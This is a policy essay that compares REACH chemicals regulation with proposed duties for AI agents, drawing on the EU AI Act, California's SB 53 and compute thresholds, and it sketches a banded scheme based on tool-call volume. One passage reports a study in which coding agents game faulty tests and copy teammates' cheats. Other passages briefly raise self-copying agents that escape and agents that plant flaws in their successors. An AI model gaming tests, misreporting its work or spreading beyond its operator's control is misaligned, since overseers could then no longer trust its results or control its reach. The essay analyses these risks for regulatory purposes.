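### When agents need duties before wide use

Legislators can ask the same break-even question about AI agents. A volume threshold spares companies the cost of testing products that do little harm until people use them a great deal. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how much harm an agent could do below the threshold. If a duty has a fixed yearly cost, it pays for itself at:

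actions per year = cost of the duty ÷ (share of harm prevented × expected harm per action)

Suppose testing and monitoring an agent cost $100,000 a year and prevent half the harm. The first three rows below use the payment, loan and dam agents from the earlier comparison of equal products. The fourth agent has a one-in-a-million chance per action of causing a $1 trillion disaster.

| Agent | Expected harm per action | Actions per year at which the duty pays for itself |
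|---|---|---|
| Card payments | $0.001 | 200 million |
| Business loans | $1 | 200,000 |
| Dam gates | $1,000 | 200 |
| Possible $1 trillion disaster | $1 million | 0.2 |

The last agent would justify the duty before its first action. But nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance of an unprecedented disaster. If the true chance were one in a trillion, the break-even point would rise to 200,000 actions. Legislators would therefore have to rely on features of the agent that testers can observe and that make it dangerous to wait for high volume before imposing the duty.

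Catastrophic harm from a single use is the clearest hazard that triggers duties at any volume. If an agent could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, one determined user could be enough to cause a disaster. There might be no earlier sign of trouble, so the developer would have to test the agent and restrict access before any outside customer used it.

Waiting is also dangerous when a release is irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), it cannot retrieve the copies people have made. A test triggered by the volume of deployment would come too late, because deployment is zero until the weights are published. The parallel with persistent chemicals is close but imperfect. A persistent chemical accumulates as long as releases continue, while a published model may become less dangerous as defences improve, or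 more dangerous as people find better ways to use it. This uncertainty justifies testing before publication, but not treating every published model as a substance of very high concern.

An agent that could copy itself to other machines would undermine volume thresholds in a different way, because its operator would no longer control the volume. Suppose each agent makes 0.9 further copies on average before somebody removes it. One escaped agent then leads to about ten agents in total, including itself. If the average is 1.1 and each generation takes a week, about 140 copies are running after a year, and the number keeps growing. Chemicals don't reproduce, so REACH has no rule for this. Laws on infectious organisms would be a better model.

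An agent can also cause harm before any public deployment, for instance by introducing a flaw into its successor while working inside the developer's company. REACH is a partial precedent for regulating such internal work. Its authorisation rules apply to a company that uses a listed substance, even if it never sells any, but they exempt scientific research. If an AI law copied that exemption unchanged, it could exempt nearly everything an AI developer does internally, since developing AI is research. A narrower exemption could cover experiments on a sealed network but not agents with access to the company's working systems.

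Of these features, irreversible release and internal use should trigger duties only in combination with a severe capability. A calendar assistant whose weights anyone can download, for example, is impossible to recall but hardly dangerous. The ability to spread without permission is probably enough by itself to trigger duties. The Morris worm of 1988 contained no instructions to destroy anything, yet its copies slowed thousands of computers until they were unusable.

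A developer should be able to show that exposure is practically impossible, as with transistors containing gallium arsenide. If an agent runs only on an isolated test network, the main duty would be to keep it there. Permission to release it would be a separate decision. The duty to test would need a trigger that is known before testing, as tonnage is for chemicals. The computing power used in training is one candidate.

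### Whether any capability could count as catastrophic

A critic might object that someone with enough imagination can link almost any capability to catastrophe. An agent that can send emails could send the false rumour that starts a bank run, and one that can book deliveries could order the ingredients for a bomb. If such stories were enough to trigger duties, every agent would owe the strictest ones from its first day and the volume thresholds would have no effect. Small developers would suffer most, and large ones might encourage the alarm to keep competitors out.

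Chemicals law raises a similar worry because the "equivalent level of concern" criterion in Article 57 is open-ended. Keller and Heckman wrote in 2023 that the Commission intended to expand the list of substances of very high concern from 224 to more than 10,000. But authorities do reject proposals. In 2015 Sweden proposed HDDA, a chemical that causes skin allergies, and the EU did not list it because nobody could demonstrate an equivalent level of concern.

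REACH's list includes known and presumed carcinogens but not suspected ones. Legislators could likewise require strong evidence that an agent is hazardous, from a test in which it completes a dangerous task from start to finish, such as breaking into a realistic practice network. A plausible story about what the agent might do would not count. The test should also measure how much the agent adds to what people can already do. Anyone can already send a false rumour by email, so an agent that does the same hardly changes the chance of a bank run.

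This reply works better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because there is still no accepted test of the whole process for biological weapons. If the duty applied only after a complete demonstration, an agent might already be dangerous by then. Legislators could set a somewhat lower threshold, for instance the ability to complete the hardest few steps of the task, and accept that the duty would also apply to some harmless agents.

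The harm from those false alarms depends on the duty. If an assessment costs $20,000 and one flagged agent in 100 is dangerous, finding that one costs $2 million, which is small compared with the damage from a catastrophe. If the duty is a ban, society loses the benefits of the 99 harmless agents. A broad trigger is therefore reasonable for testing and record-keeping, but a ban needs much stronger evidence.

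A short legal list of dangerous capabilities, with a procedure for changing it, would also reduce reliance on imagination. REACH requires a written dossier and a comment period before authorities list a substance, and it requires them to remove a substance from the authorisation list if new information shows that it no longer qualifies. The removal rule would be especially useful for AI agents, because a capability that is dangerous now may be harmless once defenders have adapted.

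The weakness of this procedure is that it is slow. If member states disagree at first but then agree unanimously, the time limits in Article 59 add up to 135 days. At the current rate of growth, the time horizons of leading agents would more than double in that time. Authorisation takes far longer, since the deadline for applications must fall at least 18 months before the ban begins.

REACH has a faster route for emergencies. Under Article 129, an EU country with justifiable grounds for urgent action can restrict a chemical provisionally, and the Commission has 60 days to decide whether to allow the measure. The Commission reports that countries have successfully used this clause only twice, for ammonium salts in cellulose insulation and for wood treated with creosote. A similar power over agents would let a regulator act on a newly discovered capability before completing the full procedure,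 though the regulator would probably need to use it more often than EU countries have.

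## Many small exposures that add up

A river carries many chemicals, but a company that registers one of them under REACH normally assesses only that substance and only its own tonnage. Its calculation can therefore leave out the same substance from other companies, as with the ten sellers of the cleaning ingredient, and different substances that harm the same fish.

Several uses of a single substance at one site, each with a low risk, can add up to an unacceptable risk. In *Basic principles for the development of a concept for environmental exposure assessments*, written for the German Environment Agency, Groß, Bunke and Gartiser (2011) assigned the task of adding up the uses to whoever has the figures. A registrant adds up its own uses, a tannery adds up its uses of products that contain the same ingredient, and national authorities add up the exposure from all registrants when they evaluate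 the substance. REACH gives nobody a similar duty for the accidental mixtures of different substances that form in a river or a human body.

### Adding the risk ratios

The simplest way to assess a mixture is to add the risk ratios of its ingredients. Suppose five substances in a river each have a ratio of 0.4. Each passes on its own because 0.4 is below the limit of 1, but their sum is 2.0, twice the limit.

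Toxicologists call this rule concentration addition. It treats every chemical as a stronger or weaker version of the same poison, so half the safe dose of one plus half the safe dose of another makes one full safe dose. In *Including a Mixture Allocation Factor in the REACH Revision is Crucial*, a policy paper in *Science*, Backhaus, Scholze and colleagues (2025) explain that toxicologists developed the rule for chemicals that act in similar ways, and that 30 years of evidence supports it for mixtures in general. Chemicals amplified or weakened each other's effects enough to matter in only about 5% of mixture experiments. In one study they cite, a mixture of 15 phthalates and pesticides caused malformed reproductive organs in rats, although each chemical's dose was too low to do visible harm alone.

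The sum is no more precise than the values added to produce it. Assessment factors differ so much between substances that a total of 2.0 could come with a wide margin of safety or a narrow one.

### The mixture factor and the "risk cup"

A registrant can't calculate the total because it doesn't know which other chemicals its product will combine with. The proposed mixture assessment factor would allow for this by lowering the limit for every substance in advance. With a factor of 5, the highest acceptable ratio would fall from 1 to 0.2, so the ratios of five substances at that limit would add up to 1.

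Backhaus and colleagues call it a mixture allocation factor and explain it with a "risk cup", an idea the US Environmental Protection Agency developed for pesticides. The cup is full when the combined ratio reaches 1, and the factor sets the largest share of it that one substance may fill. The table applies a factor of 5 to the even mixture above and to an uneven one.

| Substance | Even mixture, now | Even mixture, factor of 5 | Uneven mixture, now | Uneven mixture, factor of 5 |
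|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.65 | 0.65 |

In the uneven mixture, only the makers of A and B have to act. A factor of 5 lowers the total more than necessary, since a factor of about 2.7 would have brought it to 1. But a factor of 5 would be far too small for a mixture of 50 substances, because each could have a ratio of 0.2 and the total would be 10.

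Backhaus and colleagues report proposals that range from 5 to 100. They suggest starting at 5 and revising the figure as data improve. They cite a study of declining sperm quality in which people's combined exposures were 5 to 100 times the acceptable total. Cutting every exposure fivefold would bring only the lowest of those totals within the limit.

### Objections to a uniform factor

*Action 6* (2025), by the industry association Cefic, opposes adding any such factor to REACH. It cites a Cefic-commissioned study of chemicals in surface water, in which about 10% of samples showed a possible combined risk. Existing assessments of single substances would detect about half of those cases. In the other half, a few substances dominated the risk, and Cefic says that laws on water quality and industrial emissions, among others, largely deal with them already. It expects a general factor to make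 many substances "unsafe on paper" and drive some off the market for little benefit.

The household cleaner illustrates Cefic's point. At 100 tonnes a year, its ingredient has a ratio of 0.55, which would fail a limit of 0.2. The most the company could sell each year would drop from 182 tonnes to 36. The company might pass again by paying for long-term tests that justify a higher safe level. Regulators would then know more about the ingredient, but the same amount would still reach the river.

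Cefic's 10% is probably too low, however, because researchers find only the chemicals they test for. According to Backhaus and colleagues, unidentified chemicals may cause more than 90% of the toxic effects observed in samples from people and the environment. Regulating only the few dominant substances would also require knowing which they are. *Evaluation of the potential approaches to risk assessment of unintentional chemical mixtures*, a review for UK REACH, found it practically impossible to identify them in advance, because they vary by place, time and population. A lower limit on the ratio affects whichever substances have high ratios, so no one has to identify the dominant ones first. In an earlier reply to a REACH consultation, Cefic itself wrote that the data supported a targeted factor for environmental assessments.

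EU law still does not require a mixture factor, as Lorusso confirmed in September in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026). The Commission has shelved the wider revision of REACH, but it could add a factor by amending Annex I. In August, its environment department publicised the *Science* paper in *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* (European Commission, 2026), but said it expected no major changes to REACH soon. The Commission has also asked its scientific advisers to update their 2011 opinion on mixtures, according to CosmeticOBS's *Assessment of chemical mixtures* (2026). In Britain, the Royal Society has urged the government to quickly introduce precautionary rules for mixtures in water and refine them as the evidence improves.

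### Many companies, each below the threshold

Messages from different companies' agents can add up in the same way. The benefits office described earlier could handle 100 more messages a day than it normally received. If one company's agents send it 25 a day, they use a quarter of the spare capacity, a ratio of 0.25. Forty such companies would send 1,000 a day, a combined ratio of 10. Each would send only about 9,000 messages a year, so none would reach a threshold of 10 million tool calls per company.

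A uniform factor of 5 would not solve this, because the forty companies, each limited to 20 messages a day, would still send 800 in total. The office could do better by limiting the total, because it receives all the messages and knows how many it can answer.

Adding up different kinds of agent activity is harder. Backhaus and colleagues point out that climate scientists convert every greenhouse gas into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide before adding them up. There is no such conversion for tool calls, because they vary so much in the harm they can do. A regulator could usefully count the messages that agents send to one office, or the orders they place through one payment network, but a national total of tool calls would mean little.

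### Many copies of one model

Businesses that run the same model can lose their backup just when they need it, like the hospitals that could not take each other's patients when all their booking agents failed. Suppose 20 pharmacies in a city use agents to process prescriptions. Each agent is down one day in 100, and the pharmacies that stay open can serve the customers of up to two that close.

| | Agents fail independently | All agents fail together |
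|---|---|---|
| Days each pharmacy is out of action per year | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| Total for 20 pharmacies | 73 pharmacy-days | 73 pharmacy-days |
| How often more than two are out on the same day | About 1 day in 1,000 | 1 day in 100 |
| Pharmacy-days per year that nobody can cover | About 0.4 | 73 |

The total number of failures is the same, but customers go without a pharmacy about 190 times as often when the failures coincide. Adding up each pharmacy's risk would miss this difference.

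A mixture factor would not help either. If each pharmacy gave its agent only a fifth as many prescriptions, but five times as many pharmacies used the same model, just as many prescriptions would depend on that model. Better measures would be to use a different model in some pharmacies, keep staff who can process prescriptions by hand, or install each update in one pharmacy before the other 19. To see where such measures are needed, a regulator would have to know how much activity depends on each model across all its customers.

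### Failures that spread between agents

Agents can also affect each other's behaviour. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, cites the 2010 Flash Crash. Stock-trading programs reacted to one another and temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, although none had malfunctioned. The brief also cites an experiment in which two language models together produced insecure software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when they worked separately. That experiment was about people who deliberately combine models to get around their safeguards, so it is weak evidence about accidents.

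Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads between agents that were not told to cheat. The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents and were preregistered, meaning that Vaid recorded the design and predictions beforehand. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade workarounds and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

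When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Many agents still cheated when the cheat they saw had been rejected. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

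Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the rest. Part of that gap may arise because an agent that cheats first and is then copied also ends up with a cheating neighbour. But Vaid also found a large effect in experiments that avoided this problem by controlling what agents saw. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds instead of 30%.

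These results are good evidence that agents' failures need not be independent, and that testing one agent alone can badly understate how often it will misbehave in a group. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in real deployments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results measure how cheating spreads more than how often it starts. Every task was a coding problem with a faulty test, and most experiments used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

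Agents at separate companies also rarely see each other's work. One pharmacy's agent can't copy a shortcut from another pharmacy's agent if the two share no records. The experiments are most relevant to teams of agents that share code or memory within one company.

### Who could keep a count for the whole sector

A developer can count all the calls to its model through its own service, so it has a good view of how many businesses depend on that model. It can't see its competitors' figures or how downloaded copies are used. A business that runs agents from several providers can add up its own use, like the tannery with several products. A benefits office or payment network can count everything that agents send it, but only if it can tell agents from people. Nugteren recommends giving agents verifiable identifiers, which would help it tell them apart.

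Probably only a public authority could combine these counts. Competing developers would be reluctant to show each other their usage figures, and competition law might forbid it. ECHA already receives the tonnage of every company that registers a substance, but publishes only ranges. An AI regulator could collect confidential yearly totals for each model and for a few important kinds of action, such as payments.

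In the EU, the AI Office would be the obvious candidate. Nugteren notes that developers of the largest general-purpose models report serious incidents to the Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, so nobody gets a complete picture when an incident involves both. The brief proposes that the Office coordinate investigations that span several providers. Even then, it may be difficult to work out which agent was to blame. In a study Nugteren cites, an AI system with access to the logs identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures and the exact step in only 14.2%. A count of how many businesses rely on each model would be useful before anything went wrong and wouldn't require assigning blame.

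The authority would also need a rule for what happens when the total safe limit is reached. Backhaus and colleagues raise this problem for new chemicals that enter a market where existing ones already account for all the exposure considered safe. If the benefits office accepted its 100 extra messages a day on a first-come basis, the first four companies would use all of them. Equal shares would give each of the forty companies 2.5 messages a day, and less whenever another company joined. The office might do better to answer the most urgent claims first, whichever company sent them.

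## Joint capability and reach triggers in AI law, and a banded scheme for agents

The fourth premise of the case for agents is that duties attached to bands would reduce harm in time. No legislature has tried bands of agent activity, so the evidence must come from laws that combine capability with something else. The EU's AI Act is the nearest case, because it refers to both a model's capabilities and its reach.

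### How the AI Act combines capability and reach

The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other firms build into their products. Its heaviest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports.

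Article 3(65), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page reproduces, defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and can spread widely through products built on the model. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. Reach alone therefore does not meet the definition, because the model must also have advanced capabilities.

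The Act's preamble has a looser rule. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant effect on the market because of its reach. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties.

Article 51 determines which developers owe the duties. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, lists two ways a model can qualify. The first is to have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the law presumes of any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The second is designation by the Commission, which can designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

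Before designating a model, the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Four concern the model's size, its training data, the computation used to train it, and the kinds of input and output it handles. A fifth covers test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The last two are the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered end-users. The law presumes wide reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, but the Commission must still weigh that reach with the other criteria.

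| Provision | Role of capability | Role of reach | How they combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3(65), definition | Always necessary | One of two ways to complete the condition | Jointly, unless foreseeable harm replaces reach |
| Recital 111, preamble | Sufficient | Sufficient | As alternatives |
| Article 51, first route | Sufficient, and presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | None | Capability alone |
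| Article 51, second route, with Annex XIII | Considered | Considered | As factors to weigh |

In practice the first route is the main one. A developer whose model passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if nobody uses the model yet. A model at half that figure could have 50,000 business users, but its developer would owe none of the extra duties until the Commission designated the model.

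Low reach is an uncertain defence. The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows a developer to argue that its model lacks advanced capabilities or poses no systemic risk "for other reasons", but explains only the first argument. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models they never release. Under the Commission's FAQ, the Act covers models that a company uses internally for processes essential to a service it sells.

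The Commission hasn't made the reach criteria more precise. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and moved work on the systemic-risk criteria to a lower-priority list. Officials can respond to an unusual model by weighing factors case by case, but a company can't tell in advance whether the duties will apply to it.

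### Where agents fit in the AI Act

The Act has no separate category for agents, according to the European Commission's page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* The Commission applies the rules for models and for AI systems to agents, and says a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" when it designates a model under the second route. It calls its views on agents preliminary.

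That decision concerns the model, but much of the danger comes from how people deploy it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent built on another company's model creates two regulated products, often with different companies responsible for them. The paper advises the agent's provider to start with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects. This inventory is close to the exposure information a banded scheme would need.

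The Act's rules for AI systems depend on purpose, not volume of use. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but for one that answers customers and issues refunds, the Act usually requires little more than disclosing that it is an AI. The high-risk rules don't start until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, conclude that agents, whose tasks keep changing, don't fit neatly into either the high-risk or the general-purpose category. Amazon and Microsoft supported their project, but Nannini and colleagues also describe a lack of official guidance on agents.

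### Revenue in place of reach in California

California's SB 53 does impose a joint condition. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Such a developer must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks before releasing a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. Developers that pass the computing threshold but have less revenue must provide only a basic report on each new model and reports of critical safety incidents.

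Revenue measures what a company can afford, but it is a poor measure of exposure. An oil company could meet both conditions with a model that nobody uses, while a start-up could give away a model that millions of people download. The bill's history supports this reading. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed a requirement for independent audits to address opponents' concerns. They also acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

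New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, lists which companies to cover as a choice California still has to make. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know early whether the law covers it. Deployment volume would do badly on early notice, because a company learns its volume only after release.

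*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which influenced SB 53, compares four kinds of threshold on similar grounds.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When a company can know it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Revenue or number of staff | Before training | Small firms can build influential models |
| The cost of the model | Computing power used in training | Before training, as an estimate | Weak guide to risk |
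| The model | Result on a test of cyberattack skills | After training | Few tests that everyone trusts |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers may not have the figures |

The report recommends choosing a threshold that matches the law's purpose. For safety rules, it rates test results and observed impact as the most promising, despite the practical problems. It advises against using computing power alone, and generally against using company size, the second half of SB 53's test. A threshold based on impact suits duties such as monitoring better than duties about development, because a company whose duties begin only after release can't change how it trained the model.

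### Criticism of compute thresholds

The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> now covers many more models than when legislators chose it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had already pressed for a higher threshold to spare local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision.

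A higher threshold would exempt ordinary models from the rules, but it would also exempt more of the dangerous ones. Ansari argues that training computation no longer determines what the most advanced models can do, because developers can add capability later. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, might match one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> if it spends longer reasoning or tries many answers and keeps the best. Tools and memory can also turn a modest model into a capable agent.

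Developers can also reduce the computation used in training by teaching a small model to imitate a larger one or by fine-tuning an existing model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original model's training computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Under the Commission's FAQ, a company that modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one only if the change uses more than a third of the original computation, so most fine-tuning falls far below that threshold.

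Legislators can't solve this by lowering the threshold to cover every dangerous small model. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the computation needed for several harmful campaigns with that needed for everyday work such as spam detection, transcribing customer calls and predicting protein structures. It concluded that a limit low enough to block the campaigns would also disrupt much of the everyday work.

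Compute thresholds are still useful for deciding who must run the tests, because developers know a model's training compute before testing. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, call the thresholds an excellent initial filter, to be combined with capability evaluations, exemptions and regular updates. However, training compute doesn't measure how much anyone later uses the model.

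### An illustrative scheme on the REACH pattern

The scheme below is illustrative, and no legislature has considered it. It treats a million tool calls a year roughly as REACH treats a tonne. A million calls a year is about 105 sessions every working day, at the 38 calls per session in the workshop data described earlier. About 8,000 of those calls would be irreversible actions at the average rate in Anthropic's sample. There is no evidence yet that these boundaries are right.

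The company that runs the agent (the operator) counts its tool calls, and the developer of any model above a compute threshold tests the model and gives operators the results. An agent's class depends on its permissions and its worst result on any dangerous-capability test:

- A drafting agent can only read information and write drafts.
- An acting agent can change records, send messages or spend money.
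- A hazardous agent can complete some steps of a task on a legal list of dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a company network.
- An extreme-hazard agent can complete the hardest steps of such a task, or controls equipment that could kill many people if it failed once.

The operator may have up to four duties. Registration requires it to name the agent's model, tools and permissions and to forecast the next year's use. The usage data duty requires quarterly counts of tool calls, irreversible actions and people affected, with an error rate from the agent's actual work. A full risk assessment sets out what could go wrong and which controls are needed. For outside verification, an independent auditor repeats the tests and checks a sample of the logs.

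| Tool calls per year | Drafting agent | Acting agent | Hazardous agent | Extreme-hazard agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 million | None | None | Registration | Outside verification before first use |
| 1–10 million | Registration | Usage data | Full risk assessment | Outside verification before first use |
| 10–100 million | Usage data | Full risk assessment | Outside verification | Outside verification before first use |
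| Over 100 million | Full risk assessment | Outside verification | Outside verification | Outside verification before first use |

Each square also includes all the lighter duties. At 5 million calls, for example, the operator of a drafting agent only has to register it, while the operator of a hazardous agent must also report usage data and assess the risks. As under REACH, the bands determine how much an operator must find out, and the risk assessment determines which controls it needs.

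### Three agents in the scheme

| Hypothetical agent | Calls per year | Class | Heaviest duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar assistant that suggests meeting times | 300 million | Drafting | Full risk assessment |
| Online shop's refund agent | 4 million | Acting | Usage data |
| Security firm's agent that looks for ways into clients' networks | 60,000 | Extreme hazard | Outside verification before first use |

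A scheme based only on volume would not cover the security firm's agent. Under the AI Act, the duties for systemic risk would fall on the developer of the underlying model, and under SB 53 the security firm would have no duties unless it had trained a frontier model itself. The proposed duty would leave the firm's clients exposed to criminals while the auditor works. If several firms buy the same agent with the same permissions, one verification should be enough for all of them.

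The error rate is the useful part for the refund agent. If 40,000 of its 4 million calls a year issue refunds and 2% of those are wrong, the shop issues 800 wrong refunds a year. The shop could well miss them, since customers who are refunded too much rarely complain.

The grid is flawed because it sets a heavier duty for the calendar assistant than for the refund agent, although the assistant's mistakes mostly cause missed meetings. REACH addresses this kind of problem by letting a registrant end its safety assessment early if the substance meets none of the hazard criteria. The assistant's operator could likewise end its assessment early after showing that the agent can't change anything and that its access to people's calendars is secure.

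The dam agent from the earlier comparison makes only 1,000 adjustments a year and might do badly on every test of cyberattack skills. The scheme's grid covers it only because the definition of extreme hazard includes equipment that could kill many people. A list limited to the dangers that AI laboratories usually test for would have left it out.

### When use grows faster than the paperwork

An agent whose use doubles every week grows tenfold in less than four weeks, so duties that depend on a yearly total will take effect late. If an acting agent has made 100,000 calls a week for a year, or 5.2 million in total, and suddenly starts making a million a week, its total for the previous 52 weeks will not pass 10 million until the sixth week. If the law instead multiplied the latest four weeks by 13, the figure would reach 16.9 million after the first week. This method would need an exception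 for shops with a Christmas rush, since it would treat a seasonal peak as a yearly rate.

Even then, the operator would learn of its new duty only after the growth had begun. Recital 112 of the AI Act, on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, justifies early notice of large training runs because developers plan them and allocate computing power in advance. However, an agent can become popular without its operator having planned for it.

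Forecasts help when growth is moderately fast. The law could require an operator to start its risk assessment when it reaches half the next threshold. At the pace of Codex in early 2026, which implied tenfold growth in about seven months, the operator would have about two months to finish. With weekly doubling it would have one week, which is too short for a serious assessment.

A ceiling on calls would work better for agents whose use grows fastest. According to the California report, one permit programme under American air pollution law covers plants that emit, or have the potential to emit, more than a set tonnage. A regulator could similarly classify an agent by the most calls its software allows. An operator could stay in a lower band by setting a limit of, say, 9 million calls a year, and the software would block further calls until the operator had met the next band's duties. This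 rule would be stricter than REACH, which lets a company keep selling while it gathers the extra data.

Refusing calls can do harm, for instance if a hospital's booking agent stopped taking bookings during an epidemic. The law could let operators exceed the ceiling for 30 days if they told the regulator at once and added human checks. A ceiling wouldn't restrain people who ignored the law, but for lawful operators the duties would take effect before most of the new exposure occurred.

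### Splitting use between companies

Companies that divide an agent's work among subsidiaries resemble the ten importers with 9 tonnes each. SB 53's revenue test already adds up the revenue of all companies under common control. The same rule for tool calls would give ten subsidiaries with 9 million calls each a total of 90 million. An operator could still relabel one agent as ten, so the law should add up calls from all agents of the same class within a corporate group. Adding up calls across classes would be unfair, because a large company's harmless calendar assistants would push its one refund agent into the top band.

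Common control doesn't cover independent businesses that buy the same product. If 300 separately owned pizza shops each use the same ordering agent for 400,000 calls a year, none has to register, even though together they make 120 million calls. The agent's supplier should therefore also count use across its customers and owe the duties for the total, just as a chemical importer counts everything it imports, regardless of how many customers buy it. At 120 million calls, the supplier would need outside verification under the table.

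Companies can also split development. Under the Commission's one-third rule, three firms could modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original computation. Together they would add 90%, but none would reach the threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider. Under the illustrative scheme, the finished agent's class would depend on what it can do, regardless of how many firms had contributed.

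### The cost to small firms

If a full risk assessment costs $20,000, it adds a fifth of a cent per call at 10 million calls a year, the volume at which an acting agent first needs one. At 100,000 calls a year, it would add 20 cents per call, which could easily make a useful agent unaffordable. This is the best argument for low duties at low volume, and it resembles the argument for REACH's lowest band.

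A small firm with a popular agent still faces compliance costs that a large competitor would hardly notice. SB 53 addresses this by exempting developers with lower revenue from its heaviest duties. The California report warns against this approach because small companies can build very influential models, and it cites DeepSeek as an example. California may also be moving away from such exemptions. In November 2026, a report announced in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended baseline standards for all AI companies.

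Sharing the work would reduce the cost without exempting anyone. If 500 shops used the same refund agent, its supplier could assess it once for $40 a shop, and each shop would check only its own settings. Similarly, under the Commission's FAQ, a company that makes a large modification to somebody else's model has to document only the change. A firm that builds its own agent would have nobody to share the cost with, and a subsidy may be the only way to help it without leaving its customers less protected.

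The override for extreme hazards should apply to small firms in full, because a company with five employees can do as much damage as a large one if its agent can break into a power station.

### Who supplies the figures

No single company has all the information the scheme needs. The model's developer has the test results, while the operator knows the permissions and the number of calls.

According to Meyers and colleagues, the AI Act doesn't require the developer of a model without systemic risk and the businesses that build on it to tell each other about serious incidents. If the refund agent ran on such a model and began paying the wrong customers, the shop could fix its own copy without warning anyone else. The scheme would have to require operators to report such failures to the developer, and the developer to warn other operators.

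Operators would also have reason to misclassify their agents. The California report mentions a New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and many did not comply. Permissions and tool calls are at least easier to check than most such judgments. Of the 20 ways of governing AI while it is in use that Ansari examined, 15 rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates, and none is adequate against a capable state that wants to evade them.

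Inspectors would be scarce as well. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the EU's enforcement powers took effect. If each of them could check one risk assessment a week for 45 weeks, the unit would check 1,620 a year. That is about 5% of 30,000 assessments, the same share of dossiers that REACH originally required to be checked, and the German studies found that many poor dossiers got through under that system.

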